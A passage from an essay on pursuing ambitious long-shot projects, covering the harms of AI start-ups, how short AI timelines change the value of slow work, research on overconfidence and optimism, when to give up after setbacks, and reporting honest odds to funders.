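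One commenter thought almost all start-ups are good for the world, except a few that try to build very powerful AI or speed up AI research. But people worried about AI are unusually likely to found companies of that kind, because they noticed earlier than most investors how valuable such technology could be. Another commenter first claimed that every for-profit company started by safety-conscious people had done net harm, then narrowed the claim to companies building general-purpose frontier models. Others named Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally, and Gray Swan AI, which works on making them harder to misuse, as helpful companies.

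A company's good intentions may not survive commercial pressure, and safeguards can backfire. OpenAI capped its investors' profits, limiting the earliest investors to 100 times what they put in. A commenter argued that this encouraged the company to aim for returns far above the cap, since only the excess would go to its nonprofit. The commenter proposed that a start-up instead sell someone an option to buy it for a billion dollars, so that its owners would gain nothing from growing beyond that. Neither the cap nor the option changes what the company's technology does once it exists.

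A policy campaign can do harm even when it succeeds, as Bullock feared would happen with the Great American AI Act. A weak law can also use up a rare chance to legislate, since legislators who believe they have dealt with AI may not return to it for years. Advocates should therefore decide before negotiations begin which versions of a bill they would rather see fail.

### What short timelines change

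If powerful AI arrives soon, some projects will finish too late to matter. Suppose that once AI systems can do most research themselves, any unfinished method becomes worthless. If each year has the same probability *s* of passing without AI reaching that point, taking *t* years to finish multiplies a project's expected value by *s* to the power *t*.

If a long shot would take three years and be worth 100 times as much as the alternative, its break-even probability of success depends on how long the alternative takes.

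| Chance that powerful AI arrives in a given year | Alternative pays off after one year | Alternative pays off after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 1.23% | 0.81% |
| 25% | 1.78% | 0.56% |
| 50% | 4% | 0.25% |

Short timelines therefore count against slow work, whether or not it is a long shot. When the yearly chance is 50%, the three-year project needs four times the original odds to be as worthwhile as a job that helps within a year, but only a quarter of the original odds to be as worthwhile as five years of training before doing anything useful.

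The assumption that late work is worthless is too strict. A half-finished method could still help the AI systems that take over the research, or the people checking them, and governments will need rules for powerful AI after it arrives. Projects like these lose less value from short timelines than the table implies.

Planning around a single date is also a mistake. If someone thinks AI is equally likely to arrive within two years or after more than ten, the three-year project has a half chance of finishing in time, so it keeps half its value. Its break-even probability rises only from 1% to 2%, assuming the one-year job would always finish in time. Someone who planned around "about two years, to be safe" would dismiss the project as too late.

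Faster AI progress can also make the option to stop more valuable, because AI agents can build a first version sooner. In the earlier example, running the same test at two months instead of six doubled the expected gain. But a passing result on today's model may not hold for the models that matter.

People who expect AI soon still have reason to keep some savings and protect their health, because their later career may matter. In the example with two equally likely dates, someone who spent all their savings and worked to exhaustion would have a 50% chance of beginning the most useful decade of their working life with no money and in poor health.

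## Does it help, and is it rational, to believe more than the evidence supports?

Maya can give her project an 8% chance, start it because the break-even probability is 2.3%, and look forward to work every morning. Neither her decision nor her mood conflicts with her estimate, though people might call either one optimistic. Her calibration suffers only if she comes to believe, without new evidence, that the chance is 30%. Some economists have argued that a false belief like this can be useful.

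### How confidence could keep someone working

The most familiar argument is that people who expect to succeed try harder and give up less easily. In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2002) worked out when this benefit outweighs the harm of being wrong. Their explanation starts from weakness of will. People give too much weight to the present, so they plan to work tomorrow but would rather not when tomorrow comes.

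Suppose the next stage of a project takes 4 units of effort and success would be worth 100. Planning ahead, a researcher wants to do the work if the chance of success is above 4%. But when the time comes, she counts future benefits at only half their value, so she does the work only if the chance is above 8%. If she learns that it is 7%, she quits, even though she had earlier wanted to continue at those odds.

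Now suppose her real chance of success is equally likely to be 3%, 7% or 20%. If she never finds out which, she uses the average of 10% and keeps working.

| Real chance | She never finds out | She finds out, and overweights the present | She finds out, and sticks to her plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Works: −1 | Quits: 0 | Quits: 0 |
| 7% | Works: 3 | Quits: 0 | Works: 3 |
| 20% | Works: 16 | Works: 16 | Works: 16 |
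| Average gain | 6 | 5.3 | 6.3 |

Not knowing her odds helps the researcher only because she would quit if she learned they were 7%. Someone who sticks to her plans does best by learning her odds. A researcher who tends to quit too early might therefore do better to promise a colleague weekly results than to avoid learning her odds.

Her ignorance isn't overconfidence, since 10% is right on average. Bénabou and Tirole describe how people become overconfident by forgetting bad news. For example, an author may dwell on the one favourable review and look for reasons why the other reviewers were incompetent. But most people know, at least vaguely, that they do this, so someone who always forgets bad reviews can take little comfort from remembering only good ones. Confidence can also make people work less if they expect to succeed easily. And it can keep people working on problems they can't solve,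 which is a serious danger in a field where nobody knows which problems those are.

### Pleasant expectations and useful pioneers

Looking forward to success is enjoyable even if it never comes. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) treats this enjoyment as a real benefit and weighs it against the bad decisions that false beliefs cause. A small bias does little damage because it changes decisions only slightly. Suppose each percentage point by which someone overestimates their odds adds 1 unit of pleasure, while the resulting bad decisions remove 0.1 units times the square of the overestimate. Overestimating by 5 points then gives a net gain of 2.5 units, by 10 points no net gain, and by 20 points a net loss of 20 units.

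In their model the bias should shrink as mistakes do more harm, so the argument justifies only a small bias about a project that will take a year and perhaps someone's savings. People in the model are also drawn to gambles with a small chance of a very large payoff, which describes most ambitious solo projects. The calculation counts only the believer's own well-being. A funder who pays for the project shares the losses from a mistaken belief but doesn't get the pleasure of expecting success.

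Pleasant beliefs don't necessarily make people work harder. *A Behavioral Defense of Rational Expectations* describes someone who can believe whatever feels best. Because effort is unpleasant, this person believes that everything will turn out well without it, and so doesn't try.

Overconfident people may also help others at their own expense. Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to pursue a new direction that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. If the first two make the same choice, the third should copy them even if her own clue disagrees, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so later choices reveal nothing about people's private clues. The group settles on the wrong choice about 16% of the time. If 25 researchers all followed their own clues, the majority would be wrong only about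 2% of the time.

Bernardo and Welch (2001), in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, argue that overconfident founders provide useful information to others because they act on their own judgement instead of following the crowd. They also fail more often, so a group does best with only a certain share of them. This is a reason for a field to want some overconfident people, but it doesn't give any individual a reason to become one. The benefit also depends on others seeing what these people do, so a researcher who quietly abandons an unusual idea teaches the field very little. A funder can get the same benefit by paying well-calibrated people to try unpopular directions and publish the results.

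### Does optimism improve results?

Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, first asked people how optimistic someone *should* be. Participants said that people should see the odds accurately while making a decision, but be optimistic once they have decided and need motivation. That advice is sensible if optimism improves performance, so Tenney and colleagues tested whether it does.

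Researchers gave people a practice test and then told them, at random, to expect either a good or a poor result on the real one. This changed their expectations. When the test was guessing strangers' ages from photographs, people told to expect a good result thought they would get 66% right, while the others expected 44%. Other participants, who knew that the groups differed only in what they had been told, predicted how each group would do.

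| Task | Score, high expectations | Score, low expectations | Actual difference | Predicted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages | 42.7% | 39.4% | 3.3 points | 14.2 points |
| Mathematics | 45.3% | 44.0% | 1.3 points | 12.4 points |
| Finding a figure hidden in a picture | 46.4% | 44.1% | 2.3 points | 17.2 points |

Chance could easily explain all three actual differences. When Tenney and colleagues repeated the mathematics test in person with Berkeley participants, the scores were 54.4% and 54.0%, while the people predicting the scores expected a gap of almost 29 points.

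Optimism did make people persist. In the picture search, where participants could quit at any time, the optimistic group searched for 15 minutes, about 21% longer than the other group's 12.4, and found about 5% more figures.

This supports half of Bénabou and Tirole's argument, that confidence keeps people going. The tests lasted only minutes, and persistence could matter far more in a year-long project, where quitting early rules out later success. But persistence is valuable only if the project is worth continuing, and among the inventors who had been advised to quit, the optimists kept spending the most.

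Studies of actual founders are less encouraging. *Entrepreneurs' Optimism and New Venture Performance* (Hmieleski and Baron, 2009) found that new firms grew more slowly when the people running them were more optimistic about life in general. *Curb Your Enthusiasm* (De Meza and colleagues, 2019) followed British employees who later started businesses, and measured their optimism by comparing their forecasts of their own finances with what happened. Those with above-average optimism earned about 30% less from their businesses than those with below-average optimism.

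Neither result proves that optimism makes a founder worse at running a firm. Optimists may start businesses that a more realistic person would have rejected, the kind of selection Hogarth and Karelaia described. In that case, optimism does harm when they decide to start, which is when Tenney's participants wanted people to be accurate.

Some famous founders reportedly thought their companies would probably fail. In *The Scout Mindset* (2021), a book about the benefits of seeing things accurately, Julia Galef reports that Jeff Bezos gave Amazon about a 30% chance of success and Elon Musk gave SpaceX about 10%. If they really believed those figures at the time, people can work extremely hard on something they expect to fail.

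The two cases can't show that low estimates help, since people remember them only because the companies succeeded. If 10% was right for SpaceX, about nine in ten founders with the same odds failed, and few interviewers ask those founders what they expected. Successful founders may also remember their odds as worse than they seemed at the time, since that makes a better story. The economist Philippe Jehiel has modelled how learning from a biased sample of projects makes entrepreneurs too optimistic. The Paris School of Economics reports that the bias shrinks when entrepreneurs can also see projects that nobody completed.

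### What to believe after a year without results

A useful belief can still be irrational. Evidentialist philosophers hold that only evidence can justify a belief, no matter how useful the belief would be.

People who think belief should match the evidence can accept that believing in success sometimes makes it more likely, as the philosopher William James argued in the nineteenth century. Suppose a project's chance of success is 6% plus a tenth of the chance the researcher believes it has. If she believes 20%, the real chance is 8%, so she is far too confident. The only accurate belief is about 6.7%, because 6 + 0.1 × 6.7 ≈ 6.7.

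Lena, another fictional researcher, gave her project an 8% chance of success and has no results after a year. Suppose 40% of the projects that eventually succeed have no results in their first year, and so do 80% of those that fail. The likelihood ratio is 0.5, which lowers her chance to 4.2%. A second year without results, at the same ratio, would lower it to 2.1%. If another year is worthwhile only while her chance is above 2.5%, an evidentialist would tell her to continue after the first year and stop after the second, and she could follow that advice without ever believing that she will probably succeed.

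#### Deciding instead of predicting

Berislav Marušić, in *Evidence and Agency* (2015), argues that people shouldn't treat their own future actions as something to predict. Take someone who resolves to give up smoking and knows that most people who try fail. As Morton and Paul explain in *Grit* (2019), Marušić thinks the resolution is insincere unless she believes she will keep it. Whether she smokes is up to her, so she should settle the question by asking whether she has good reason to stop. The failure rate still matters when she decides whether to make the resolution and how to keep it.

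Something is "up to" Lena in Marušić's sense if she won't fail at it as long as she keeps trying. She can therefore resolve to work for another year and believe that she will, even though many people in her position give up. She can't resolve that her method will work, or that a laboratory will use it. Morton and Paul object that people who attempt something difficult rarely know whether effort will be enough, so the argument covers few of the cases where perseverance matters.

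In an ambitious solo project, it covers at most the first level of success, finishing the work. Even for that level, a funder should rely on the past record, since the students who handed in their theses weeks late had presumably been sincere about the dates they predicted.

#### Being slower to give up

Morton and Paul's own view applies more widely. They argue that when the evidence is inconclusive, rational people can differ about how much of it they should need before changing their minds. Within the range of rational standards, a person may choose one that suits her goals. A student who hasn't yet chosen a subject can rule out English after one disastrous essay. Once she has committed herself to physics, she should need more than one bad exam to conclude that she can't do it. If people reacted to every setback as an uninvolved observer would, they would abandon most of the difficult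 things they try as soon as things went badly.

Lena might, for example, keep her estimate until the evidence against her reaches four to one.

| | At the start | After one empty year | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | 8% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Lena | 8% | 8% | 2.1% |

She changes her plan in response to the first bad year, keeps that year in mind, and lowers her estimate sharply after a second bad year. Her stricter standard applies only to evidence that comes after she has committed, so just starting a hopeless project can't make it reasonable.

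This view covers success that depends on the world as well as on effort, because Lena is judging whether continued effort will be enough. But her estimate is badly calibrated for a year, since 4.2% of projects like hers succeed after an empty first year, not 8%. Morton and Paul mainly discuss plain beliefs, such as "I can still do this", and their argument is more convincing for those than for exact probabilities. Their argument also gives Lena little freedom when the evidence is clear. If she has good records of similar projects, or a laboratory has just released the same method, she has no excuse for interpreting the news differently from anyone else.

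Morton and Paul worry that a person who sees her chances accurately will keep switching to easier goals that are almost as good. A doctoral student, for example, might leave for law school. This is less of a problem for an ambitious project, because success would be worth so much more than the alternative. A 4.2% chance already gives Lena a good enough reason to continue, so believing 8% would help her only if the lower number would weaken her motivation.

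Perseverance is also riskier for some people than for others. Morton and Paul suggest that people with very little money should keep watching for signs of failure even after committing themselves, because a setback that someone else could absorb might ruin them. A researcher with no savings whose grant is about to end should probably do the same.

### People who never try

People sometimes need to raise their estimates to make them accurate. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky describes "anxious underconfidence", a fear of failing that is out of proportion to the consequences of failure. One person he advised liked physics but had chosen nursing because it was certain to work out. Another thought they would need three months of practice to be ready for a demanding programming interview, when they could easily have tried one to find out.

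Yudkowsky estimates that about 90% of his in-person advice on confidence is to aim higher and 10% is to be more careful. The people he talks to aren't typical, so this doesn't contradict the finding that most business owners overrate their chances.

Some of these people estimate the odds correctly but require too high a chance of success. Someone who refuses to try anything with less than an even chance will turn down a 10% chance of a result worth 40 times the alternative, although on average that project is worth four times as much. This person needs to lower the chance they require, because persuading them that the chance is 60% would only replace one mistake with another.

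Some would-be researchers underrate their ability, and they can often find this out with little effort. They could spend a weekend on the first experiment, or ask someone in the field what is wrong with a two-page write-up. Yudkowsky considers it a sign that fear is to blame when a person avoids such a test even though failing it would do no real harm. General encouragement is a poor substitute for testing because it also reaches people who are already too confident.

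### What to tell a funder

Even if Lena can reasonably go on believing 8% after her empty year, she shouldn't give only that figure in an application for a second grant. Morton and Paul's reason for reacting slowly to setbacks is that the person doing the work has to keep going. That reason doesn't apply to a funder, who needs the observer's figure of 4.2%. If Lena gives her own figure instead, she should describe the empty year fully enough for the funder to work out the observer's.

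Applicants are sometimes confident for reasons they can't put into words, as Yudkowsky said he had been about his Harry Potter story. They can report this honestly by giving two numbers: "The evidence I can show you supports about 8%. My hunch is closer to 20%, and I can't fully explain why." The funder can then decide how much weight to give the hunch, and after a few projects can check whether the applicant's hunches have been accurate.

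An applicant who gives only the higher number and believes it may be more persuasive. Bénabou and Tirole note that people who believe in their own ability, rightly or wrongly, find it easier to convince others. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2009) lists more credible bluffing among the claimed advantages of overconfidence. In a grant round, that advantage harms the funder and applicants who gave honest odds. An applicant who sincerely believes an inflated figure isn't lying, but she is still to blame for misleading the funder if she kept that belief by never checking whether a laboratory had already built the same tool.

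Applicants may fear that they will lose funding if they give honest odds. Tenney told the David Eccles School of Business that people expect and value optimism when founders pitch to investors, whether or not it helps the business much. An applicant can meet some of that expectation without inflating the odds by explaining how much success would matter and what she has given up to attempt the project. Galef recounts that Bezos told potential investors there was a 70% chance they would lose their money, and enough of them invested anyway.

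An applicant's estimate may also change after the grant arrives. If Lena concludes halfway through the year that her chance of success has fallen below her threshold for stopping, she should tell the funder then, while there is still money to return or spend on something better.
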